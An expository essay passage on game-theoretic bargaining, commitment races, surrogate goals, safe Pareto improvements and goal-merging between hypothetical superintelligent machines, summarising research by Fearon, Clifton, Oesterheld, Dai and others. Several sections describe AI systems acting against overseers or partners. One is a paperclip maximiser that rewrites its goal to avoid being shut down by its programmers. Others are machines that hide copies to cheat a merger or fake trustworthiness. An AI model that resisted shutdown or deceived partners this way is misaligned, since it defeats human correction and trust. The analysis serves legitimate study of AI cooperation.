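War is possible even if neither side has secrets. Suppose both machines know that the greenfly are growing faster. The maximiser would win a war now with probability 0.6, but later with probability only 0.3. Only a tenth of the star's value comes from using it now, and the rest comes later. In a war, each side would lose a tenth of whatever is still at stake, and the winner would keep the star for good.

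Attacking now is worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, to the maximiser. If it waits, the greenfly can let it have all of the early value, which is 0.1. Later, the bargaining range will run from 0.2 to 0.4 of what remains, so the most the maximiser can get by waiting is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

The maximiser therefore attacks. If the greenfly dictate the later terms, waiting is worth only 0.28 to it. In principle, a permanent agreement that gave the maximiser 0.55 would be better for both than war now, since the greenfly would get 0.45 instead of an expected 0.3. But once the greenfly had grown stronger, fighting would be worth 0.6 of the remaining value to them, and they would demand a new agreement. This is a commitment problem, a failure to reach peace because one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal.

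In Fearon's version, the dispute continues through an endless series of periods, and the growing side makes all the demands. The declining side attacks at once if

δq₂ − q₁ > a(1 − δ)²

q₁ and q₂ are the growing side's chances of victory now and later, and a is the declining side's cost of war, measured in periods of full control of the star. The discount factor δ is again the weight of the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, q₁ is 0.4, q₂ is 0.7 and a is 1, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01. The more weight the machines give the future, the less the cost of a single war matters compared with a long and unfavourable peace.

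The maximiser would attack even if it were certain that the greenfly would never attack it, because it would otherwise have to accept a poor settlement later. The greenfly could remove that reason by giving up some of the sources of their growth, perhaps shipyards. Fearon noted a parallel in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains.

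Concessions are harder to make when the thing conceded is also a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The machines both want iron and make weapons from it, so the maximiser might refuse a small concession that would leave it weaker in the next dispute. Fearon found that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Otherwise the two sides can adjust their strength a little at a time. The machines can transfer loose iron in small amounts, so it should cause less trouble than a moon that controls the approaches to the star.

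A large advantage from striking first can also make every agreement unstable. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the maximiser wins with probability f when it attacks first and s when it is attacked, both sides will keep an agreement only if

f − a < x < s + b

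Suppose f is 0.75, s is 0.45 and war still costs each side 0.1. The maximiser will then hold back only if it gets more than 0.65, and the greenfly will hold back only if the maximiser gets less than 0.55. No share meets both conditions. Repeated dealings don't solve this, because the victim of a successful surprise attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states had often been large enough to rule out every agreement. He thought they more often narrow the range of acceptable agreements and so make other causes of war harder to overcome.

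### Incompatible commitments

Fearon assumed that two sides would find a stable peaceful outcome if one existed. Clifton dropped that assumption in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He added miscoordination to Fearon's two main causes of conflict, and argued that these three account for all costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few cases he considered implausible.

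His central example of miscoordination is incompatible commitments. Suppose the maximiser commits to fighting unless it gets at least 0.65, and the greenfly commit to fighting unless they get at least 0.45. Either demand alone could be met within the bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7, but together they add up to 1.1. If each machine committed before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight even though they agree completely about their relative strength.

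A machine might commit itself so early because it is in what *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls a commitment race. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo was writing about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats.

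The outcome of the race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other's commitments, which needn't be the order in which they make them. Two machines could therefore start racing long before they meet, each trying to limit the options of rivals that may later learn of its commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullying severely. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later, and the result is all-out war.

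The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable rules for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. For two machines with linear utility and a bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7, both rules give the maximiser 0.6 of the iron. If the greenfly's utility is instead the square root of their share, the Nash solution gives the maximiser about 0.729 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 0.726. A maximiser committed to the Nash solution and greenfly committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then fight over a difference of less than half a per cent of the iron.

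One objection is that no intelligent machine would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replied that each agent gains influence by committing before it has learned much, although all of them would benefit from waiting and thinking longer. Another objection is that costly fights are rare in human society. He answered that people find it hard to make extreme commitments, while an AGI could bind itself just by altering its code. He said he held these claims weakly and wasn't certain that the problem was big.

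The race to commit first depends on some rivals giving in. If the greenfly always fought anyone who tried to exploit them this way, and the maximiser knew it, the maximiser would gain nothing by committing first. The danger is greatest when each machine wrongly expects the other to yield.

### Indivisible prizes and spite

Fearon accepted that a prize that can't be split could logically cause a war, but he found this explanation less convincing than the others, since the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

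The loser of a lottery may still prefer to fight after the draw. Suppose the machines both want the only moon in a valuable orbit, and agree on a lottery that gives it to the maximiser with probability 0.6. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the maximiser and 0.4 to the greenfly, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if the greenfly lose, they have nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.3 to them. They will accept the result only if something binds them to it. Clifton made the same point about two countries and a holy site. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war. That seems right for any two machines able to hold a lottery.

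Spite is different because it removes the mutual loss that makes war puzzling. Clifton used "pure spite" to mean behaviour that minimises another agent's utility, which would leave the two machines as directly opposed as a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser. He thought such extremes were unlikely, and so was an agent that would rather punish its rival for ever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement.

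Milder spite still narrows the bargaining range. Suppose the maximiser counts each unit of iron the greenfly end up with as a loss of half a unit of its own. The lowest share it will accept then rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, partly because it now values the damage a war would do to the greenfly. If each machine counted every unit the other held as a loss of a full unit, the range would shrink to a single point, 0.6.

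Mutually alien goals exclude spite by definition, but the way designers build a machine could introduce it. Clifton pointed to training that rewards AI systems for doing better than their opponents. A system can improve its relative score by harming an opponent, even if it also does itself some harm. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures in nature. A paperclip maximiser trained this way might value its rivals' failures as well as paperclips.

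### Inspecting copies and making binding promises

Advanced machines may be able to overcome these obstacles much better than people can. Clifton described how an AGI might copy itself and let another AGI examine the copy until it trusted the first one's commitments. The two might also agree to a values handshake, in which they replace themselves with a single successor that serves both goals.

Inspection would help in the private information example. Strong greenfly gain nothing from proving their strength if the maximiser then offers them only 0.7, but the maximiser could promise them 0.75 in return for proof. It would then keep 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it expects from fighting them, which would raise its average result from 0.52 to 0.565. Strong greenfly would also gain, and there would be no war.

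Sometimes competition alone leads to disclosure. If others assume that a silent agent is weak, the strongest agents have a reason to reveal their strength. The next strongest then have the same reason, and so on. This doesn't happen if an agent can't reveal its strength without also revealing something that makes it vulnerable, as was the case for Japan in 1904.

Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this. The greenfly might reveal their secret weapon, and with it how likely they are to win, if the maximiser first commits not to exploit the secret. The two would then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war. In another version, copies of the machines inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. Clifton cited his 2022 work with DiGiovanni, in which they found that agents able to make such disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium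 available. This is a set of strategies that wastes nothing and from which no agent would gain by departing alone.

Clifton nevertheless gave three reasons why AGIs might still fight. Early in the development of AGI, building a more transparent successor might take so long that a machine would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start destructive wars before they could inspect another machine's workings or redesign themselves. And some facts might always be too complex to disclose. If the only way to find out when a vast machine civilisation would fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of it, a rival could struggle to get the answer or to check that the information was real.

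The first two reasons apply only weakly to machines that crossed interstellar space long ago, unless they are still bound by decisions made early on. The third could become more serious as the machines grow. For example, the greenfly's readiness to fight might depend on millions of habitats, and a copy small enough to inspect could leave out whatever determines it.

A machine that can bind itself to keep an agreement can also bind itself to an excessive demand, so the ability that solves the problem of shifting power also makes commitment races possible. Clifton warned that a small improvement in credibility might increase the losses from conflict by encouraging more threats, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove some causes of war. He suggested that agents might add fallbacks to their commitments. If their first demands were incompatible, they would try a second bargaining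 procedure, then a third if necessary.

### Surrogate goals

Some proposals accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and try to make the failure less harmful. One is the surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of Bob, a business owner whose AI agent acts for him. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has already told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and have the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

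A paperclip maximiser could do something similar for itself. Suppose the greenfly would threaten to melt a million paperclips unless the maximiser gave up a moon. Before meeting them, the maximiser might rewrite itself to be equally averse to the greenfly turning off some of their own solar collectors. The greenfly could then threaten to do that instead, and carrying out the threat would destroy no paperclips, so this would be an unusual case in which a machine serves its goal by changing it.

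A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the substitute. She must also lose as much by carrying out the new threat as the old one, and the agent must be just as likely to give in to it. She then has no reason to object, but no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats for nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues noted in the idea's favour that it doesn't harm the other side, unlike a commitment never to give in, and that Bob doesn't have to estimate how a dispute would otherwise turn out.

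They tested ways of giving a surrogate goal to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict and produce text. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. A simple instruction worked poorly. Further training on examples (fine-tuning) worked best, closely followed by a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translation in a fresh session that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

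Another test measured whether models tried to prevent money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. An agent that took the goal of preventing this too literally might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step procedure changed behaviour in such cases by about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%.

These results show that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, now several generations old, can behave as required in simple cases. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make, so the tests can't show whether a real Alice would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues also expected difficulties when a threatened agent can respond in many ways. For example, a company can answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but there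 is no obvious equivalent when someone burns money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is an arrangement that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have behaved. This matters because agents that can make binding agreements may still disagree about what would happen without one. For example, if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a deal to decide the winner by tossing a coin.

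Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoided the disagreement with a token game. Each player writes down a symbolic move, and both have committed in advance to real actions that depend on the pair of symbols. The table gives the payoffs in their example, with the first player's listed first.

| Moves | Original game | Token game |
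|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The better payoffs are possible because the second player has another real action, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, since swerving is always better for it. Under the agreement, when the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second player really concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. When both tokens are "dare", a random device makes the players really crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

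Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices when all its payoffs are halved and then increased by the same amount, so two players who would both have dared in the original game should both dare in the token game, where they get −2 instead of −9.

Making only the crash less severe could leave both players worse off. In one equilibrium of the original game, without the option to concede, each player dares with probability 1/6 and expects a payoff of about 2.67. If each lost 2 in a crash instead of 9 and nothing else changed, each would dare with probability 2/5 and expect only 2.2. In the token game, they would still dare with probability 1/6 and expect about 3.83. For the machines at the star, an agreement to make war less destructive might similarly encourage both to demand more iron, unless it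 also improved the other outcomes in the right proportion.

The guarantee assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments before the game, never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. These assumptions suit idealised maximisers but are less secure for machines that respond to labels or to a game's history. The example also relies on lossless transfers, while sending iron from one machine to another would use energy.

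*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to agents that choose computer programs to act for them. The programs include a renegotiation step that replaces a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both agents whenever the original programs would have failed to coordinate. This step resembles the fallbacks Clifton suggested for incompatible commitments.

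Sauerberg and Oesterheld also considered selling a financial security to an outsider. The players agree to take the actions that produce the highest total payoff, whatever their tokens show. They keep the payoffs their tokens would have earned in the original game and pay the outsider the rest. In Chicken without the option to concede, the outsider would receive 24 if both tokens were "dare" and nothing otherwise. If each player dares with probability 1/6, this security is worth 2/3, and selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. Two machines alone at a star have no outsider to sell to, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld pointed out that separate groups of players could exchange securities. Pairs of machines at different stars might therefore be able to use the method if they could enforce payment.

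Researchers generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player to find out how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Token games that allowed payments between the players produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them more often. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Within each method, allowing payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because the players could shift gains between them. The maximiser and the greenfly might both want to replace their conflict with a safer one, but if they can't agree on which replacement to use, they are left with the original conflict.

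## Merging goals and changing goals to secure peace

Even if the maximiser and the greenfly settle one dispute safely, their goals still differ, so the next dispute will need another agreement. A values handshake would merge them into one machine, which would remove the need for further agreements. In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious essay published on April Fools' Day, Scott Alexander (2018) imagined a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI made by aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When they meet, both know that the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6. Instead of fighting, they both rewrite themselves as a successor, built to a design they have already agreed on, that tries to turn the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

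Alexander gave several reasons for preferring this to war. The loser might be wiped out, and military preparations would use resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. A third party could easily defeat a badly weakened winner. A losing superintelligence might also do something drastic to thwart its conqueror, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. And if both sides can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

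Most of these reasons support any peace treaty, including one that divides the universe into two territories. Alexander thought merging was better than partition because the successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited best, without trading, and would present a united front to outsiders. He didn't mention that merging also removes the commitment problem, since neither original machine remains to demand new terms.

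The idea is about ten years older than his essay. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses from managers pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and then give it everything they own. They would only have to check it once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

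Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal if a third party they all trusted checked the changes. He noted that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. The maximiser and the greenfly are alone at their star, so they would have this problem from the start.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), a forum post by a writer who uses the name cousin_it, linked cooperation between AIs to the problem an AI faces when it designs its own successor. In both cases the AI has to rely on another agent that is too complex for it to understand fully, so a good theory of how AIs can cooperate should also explain how one AI can safely modify itself. A commenter pointed out that a stranger can send fake source code, while an AI that builds its own successor can watch the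 construction and test the result in a simulated world, a difference that favours Dai's proposal.

### Writing down a 60-40 mix

Suppose the two AIs in Alexander's example have 100 units of iron, of which C units become paperclips and T units become thumbtacks. Dai's weighted average would give the successor this utility function:

0.6C + 0.4T

Each unit of iron adds 0.6 to the successor's utility if it becomes paperclips and 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would have done better to fight, because it had a 40% chance of winning. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because 0.5C + 0.5T equals 50 however the iron is divided, so the successor has no reason to prefer one division over another.

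The alternative is to multiply:

C^0.6 × T^0.4

This product is highest when one more unit of iron would raise it by the same proportion in either use. That happens when 0.6/C = 0.4/T, and since C and T add up to 100, the successor uses 60 units for paperclips and 40 for thumbtacks.

| Paperclips, thumbtacks | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80, 20 | 56 | 45.9 |
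| 60, 40 | 52 | 51.0 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 100 | 40 | 0 |

People who study compromise between humans combine utilities by adding or multiplying them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls these methods the Utilitarian Sum and the Nash Product, and describes adding as the most commonly accepted method in fields from the behavioural sciences to AI development. If two machines wanted the same iron, maximising the sum of their utilities would give all of it to one of them.

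The sum also depends on the units in which each machine measures utility, and those units are arbitrary. If the thumbtack AI doubled all its utilities, it would make the same choices as before, but the merged goal would become 0.6C + 0.8T, and the successor would make only thumbtacks. The machines would therefore have to agree on how to convert one's utility into the other's before a 60-40 weighting meant anything, and each would have a reason to argue for the scale that favoured it.

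Doubling the thumbtack AI's utility multiplies every score by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, and leaves their order unchanged. But the order can depend on where each utility scale has its zero. If the thumbtack AI's utility included 20 units' worth of thumbtacks that already existed, the successor would maximise C^0.6 × (T + 20)^0.4 and use 72 units of iron for paperclips.

The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem by counting only what each side gains compared with fighting. If a war would reduce each side's expected share by 10 units, fighting is worth 50 to the paperclip AI and 30 to the thumbtack AI. The successor would then maximise (C − 50) × (T − 30), which again gives 60 and 40. The formula needs no exponents, because the values of fighting already reflect the paperclip AI's greater strength. Adding exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would count that strength twice and change the division to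 62 and 38.

### Iron and volatiles

The choice between a sum and a product matters less when the machines need different things. Suppose the star has 100 units of iron and 100 units of volatiles, which are substances such as water and ammonia that evaporate easily. The paperclip maximiser gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of iron and 0.2 from each unit of volatiles. The greenfly gets 0.2 from each unit of iron and 1 from each unit of volatiles. Either machine would get 120 units of utility from owning everything.

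| Outcome | Paperclip maximiser | Greenfly |
|---|---|---|
| An even war that destroys 20% of everything | 48 | 48 |
| Each takes half of both materials | 60 | 60 |
| The maximiser takes the iron and the greenfly take the volatiles | 100 | 100 |

War is worth 48 to each machine because each has an even chance of owning the 80% of the star that survives, and half of 80% of 120 is 48. Avoiding the destruction raises that to 60. Dividing the star by material adds another 40, so most of the possible gain over war comes from giving each machine the material it can use best.

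A successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two goals would choose this division without being told to. With equal weights, a unit of iron adds 0.5 to the sum if it becomes paperclips and 0.1 if it becomes habitats, and the reverse is true of volatiles. Any weight on paperclips between 1/6 and 5/6 gives the same result, and so does a weighted product. The precise weights hardly matter here, although they determined the outcome when both machines wanted only iron.

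Two separate machines could do as well as a merged one by splitting both materials evenly and then swapping 50 units of iron for 50 of volatiles. Merging's only advantage over trade in this example is that the machines don't have to spend resources making and enforcing a deal. That advantage would be larger if they kept discovering new uses for their materials and would otherwise have to renegotiate each time.

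A stronger machine might also refuse the even result. If the maximiser had a 0.6 probability of winning the war, the greenfly would expect only 38.4 from fighting. They would rather give up to 61 units of volatiles than fight, although those units would be worth only 12.2 to the maximiser. The machines' different needs make a deal much more valuable, but don't determine who gets most of the benefit.

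### Lotteries and disagreements about the facts

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives a counterexample to the weighted average that Dai had proposed less than two months earlier. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe and 0 otherwise, so an equal division is worthless to both. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue only whichever target was even slightly easier to reach. The other AI would expect this and refuse to merge.

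Both AIs might accept a successor that in effect tossed a coin to choose between their goals. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, because the lottery's value is an average of the outcomes' values. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the successor was irrational by the standards of ordinary decision theory. The AIs could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor with only the winner's goal, as long as the loser could not back out.

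The product form also has difficulties with chance. Suppose the successor can either make 40 units each of paperclips and terraforming machines for certain, or toss a coin and make 100 units of one and none of the other. Both original AIs would prefer the coin, which gives each an expected 50 units. A successor that multiplies the final amounts will refuse, because the product is zero whichever way the coin lands. If it multiplies the expected amounts, it will toss the coin, but once the coin has landed it will prefer to toss it again. Its designers would have to make it carry out its original plan.

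Merging is also harder when the machines disagree about the facts. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1, the contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and $1 spent elsewhere is worth 2. The AIs guess different combinations, and each is 90% sure of its own. Separately, each would try its guess, expecting 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying it. It would leave the safe alone, so both AIs would refuse to merge.

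Averaging beliefs is the wrong method. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if two parties have the same beliefs, any plan that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. (The 60-40 division of iron satisfies this theorem because it is one of many divisions that give the highest sum under equal weights.) *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the result fails when the parties' beliefs differ.

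In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing what colour it is. Each of them gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27 units, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't follow this plan, because neither of them cares about the colour itself. The robot has to see the colour and then multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to that colour. If the cake is red, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it.

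A successor built this way settles a bet between its parents. Suppose the maximiser is confident that a distant moon is rich in iron and the greenfly are confident that it isn't. Both expect to do well out of the merger, but once the successor has surveyed the moon, it will give much less weight to the goal of whichever parent was wrong. That parent will no longer exist to object. Critch and Russell also had to assume that each party knows exactly what the other believes and has finished revising its own beliefs in response, an assumption they called critical. Two machines that had just met would have to share a great deal of information to satisfy it.

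### Building and handing over to the successor

Some programs can already read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate, but their methods are crude. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan described a tournament in which such programs played the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Many entrants searched their opponents' code for a string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense, though it could be better than nothing for a program unable to analyse its opponent properly. A hostile program could presumably include the string and betray its opponent anyway.

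A commenter on cousin_it's post thought that greater intelligence would not help, because an AI able to prove its honesty would also be able to fake the proof. cousin_it answered that a merger needs no such proof. The two AIs would bargain over a successor's design, build it in a place both could monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut down. With enough care, they could arrange the process so that any cheating helped the other side.

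The commenter replied that the last step invites betrayal, since each AI would gain if only the other shut down. Giving the successor conditional instructions would remove much of that risk. If only the maximiser hands over its factories, the successor pursues only the paperclip goal. If only the greenfly hand over theirs, it builds only habitats. It adopts the merged goal once it receives both sets of assets, so neither machine weakens its own cause by going first.

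These precautions cover only what each machine knows the other has. Before the handover, the maximiser could hide a copy of itself, with enough equipment to start again, in a distant comet, then transfer everything else and pass every inspection. The successor might later face a rival it had believed was gone, or waste resources searching for one that didn't exist. One deterrent would be for the successor to stop making paperclips if it ever found such a copy. This might work because the copy would care about those paperclips too, but it would also give the greenfly a reason to plant a false copy for the successor to find.

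A machine must also have a goal that it can write down. The paperclip maximiser has one by definition. A machine based on a neural network might have goals spread across its parameters and mixed with everything else it has learned, so it might be unable to specify what it was contributing to the merged goal. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai described another barrier. An AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works apparently could not merge with one that doesn't, because the second AI would be entrusting its goal to a successor that outsiders could still switch off.

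### Arming before the merger

If the merged goal reflects each side's strength, both sides have a reason to become stronger before they merge. cousin_it suggested that if a war with a paperclip maximiser would destroy resources worth X, it would be better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. The commenter objected that this would reward the maximiser for making war against it more destructive.

A simple model shows how much this could waste. Suppose each machine starts with 100 units of iron and can turn any amount of it into weapons. They will then merge, and each goal's share of the remaining iron will equal that machine's share of the weapons. If the maximiser builds m units of weapons and the greenfly build g, the number of units that become paperclips is

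m / (m + g) × (200 − m − g)

If the greenfly build no weapons, the maximiser can claim the whole successor by building just one unit. If each machine makes its best response to the other, both build 50. The successor then receives 100 units of iron instead of 200, and each goal gets 50 units instead of 100. Even without any fighting, half of the iron has gone into weapons that the successor may never need.

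cousin_it's answer was that the machines would foresee all this and skip the arms race. They would include its predicted cost in their bargaining and merge at once. In the model, both can see that an arms race would end in equal shares, so they can agree on equal shares immediately and keep all 200 units. The same reasoning concedes that destructive power is worth having, though. If the maximiser had a button that could destroy half of what the other side valued, cousin_it wrote, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority.

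This answer works only if the machines meet before they have armed. A machine that expects to meet rivals can't make an agreement with them until it finds them, and it would do badly if it arrived unarmed, so the maximiser might build its weapons long before it reached the star. Other commenters expected the machines to exaggerate their strength once they met. A weaker side could display fake weapons, as one commenter thought North Korea had done with wooden missiles, or draw out the negotiations while it grew stronger.

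Cousin_it suggested that the machines could settle such doubts by agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real one confined to 1% of the universe. They could also promise a larger share to a side that revealed a secret advantage. But a commenter noted that a machine might have to share its code, and therefore all its secrets, to prove it would keep such a promise. The two would almost have to build the merged machine before bargaining over what it should do.

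### Changing a goal to win allies

A machine might also change its goal without merging with another agent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story about a paperclip maximiser that realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so. It rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips than being turned off.

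Much later, the machine meets machines from alien civilisations. These machines form coalitions to fight over the resources of the universe. Whenever one becomes more intelligent, its partners expect it to find better ways to betray them. Each machine therefore uses much of its added intelligence to find changes to its own goal that will make it seem trustworthy, whether or not it is.

Suppose the maximiser has a 20% chance of surviving a coalition war alone, and could make 100 units of paperclips if it survived. If it devoted half of its goal to an ally's habitats, it would halve its later output but raise its chance of survival to 80%. Its expected output would rise from 20 units to 40, so the change would serve its original goal.

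Miller and colleagues set three conditions for a machine to change its own utility function in this way. It must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. They thought a machine with no serious rivals would keep its goal. A machine with rivals couldn't rely on a good reputation alone, because an agent that can rewrite itself can betray a partner and then regain trust with another rewrite. Other agents would also be suspicious if they knew it could make itself honest and it didn't.

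Some goal changes would make conflict more likely. For example, a system could make itself refuse to accept less than 80% of a disputed sum, but if its opponent did the same, their commitments would be incompatible. Another change would exploit an enemy's malice. A maximiser that expected to meet hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips, so that the agents would try to hurt it by making them. This would serve its original goal, which values green paperclips as much as any others.

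One objection is that a machine should protect its goal from change, like Omohundro's chess robot. Miller and colleagues accepted this as the default, and under their first condition a machine changes its goal only when that serves the old one. They still saw a conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent machine would understand game theory better and so adopt a different goal. But they claimed to refute only a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their argument leaves Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle largely unaffected.

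A more serious difficulty is that one sensible change of goal can lead to a disastrous second one. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and adopt a shared goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that aims for as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose fighting would leave them with 40 units of each product, while giving in would mean 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, fighting is worth 40 and giving in is worth 50, so both give in. The original paperclip maximiser now aims to minimise paperclips, although it agreed to each change.

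A merged goal in product form would have prevented this, because a world without paperclips scores zero. It would also have made the alliance easier to blackmail, since anyone who threatened the last few paperclips could extract almost any concession. Miller and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which a machine allows a further change to its goal only if the change is also an improvement by all its earlier goals. They recognised that allies might trust such a machine less if its old goals made it easier to alter the new one.

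Allies also have to worry that the change might not be permanent. A machine could hide a virus that would later restore its old goal, perhaps erase its memory of doing so, and then sincerely adopt the new goal. The new version would not want to change back, so it would spend resources searching for the virus, and its allies would still have some doubt. Both effects make changing goals a less useful way to win trust.

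The argument has its most extreme result in what Miller and colleagues called a hyper-competitive environment, where many machines with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and one that falls slightly behind the others dies. If each machine can gain a little by caring less about its original goal and more about being a good ally or a frightening enemy, each must do so to survive. Every surviving utility function ends up with nearly all of its weight on influencing other machines. This would be a series of deliberate choices made under pressure from other machines, unlike goal drift through copying errors.

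The machines might escape by agreeing on a limit, such as always giving paperclips at least half the weight in a former paperclip maximiser's goal. But each would be tempted to go below the limit in a way that only one useful neighbour could see. Even without an agreement, a mixture of aggressive and passive machines could persist, because aggressive machines do well against passive ones and badly against each other. The original goal might also keep a small weight if the machine had protected it at the start.

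This outcome requires that every machine is barely surviving, that none has a technological lead, and that they have no way to limit the competition. Two machines that share a star with plenty of iron are not in that position. A maximiser with a star to itself, and its nearest rival many light-years away, would have even less reason to trade away its interest in paperclips.

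## Growth, distance and predation among self-replicating machines

A maximiser with a star to itself still has a reason to expand quickly, because other stars also have iron and the greenfly may reach them first. Either machine could claim distant stars with self-replicating probes (also called von Neumann probes), spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. Each copy flies to another star and does the same, so a single launch could eventually settle a galaxy.

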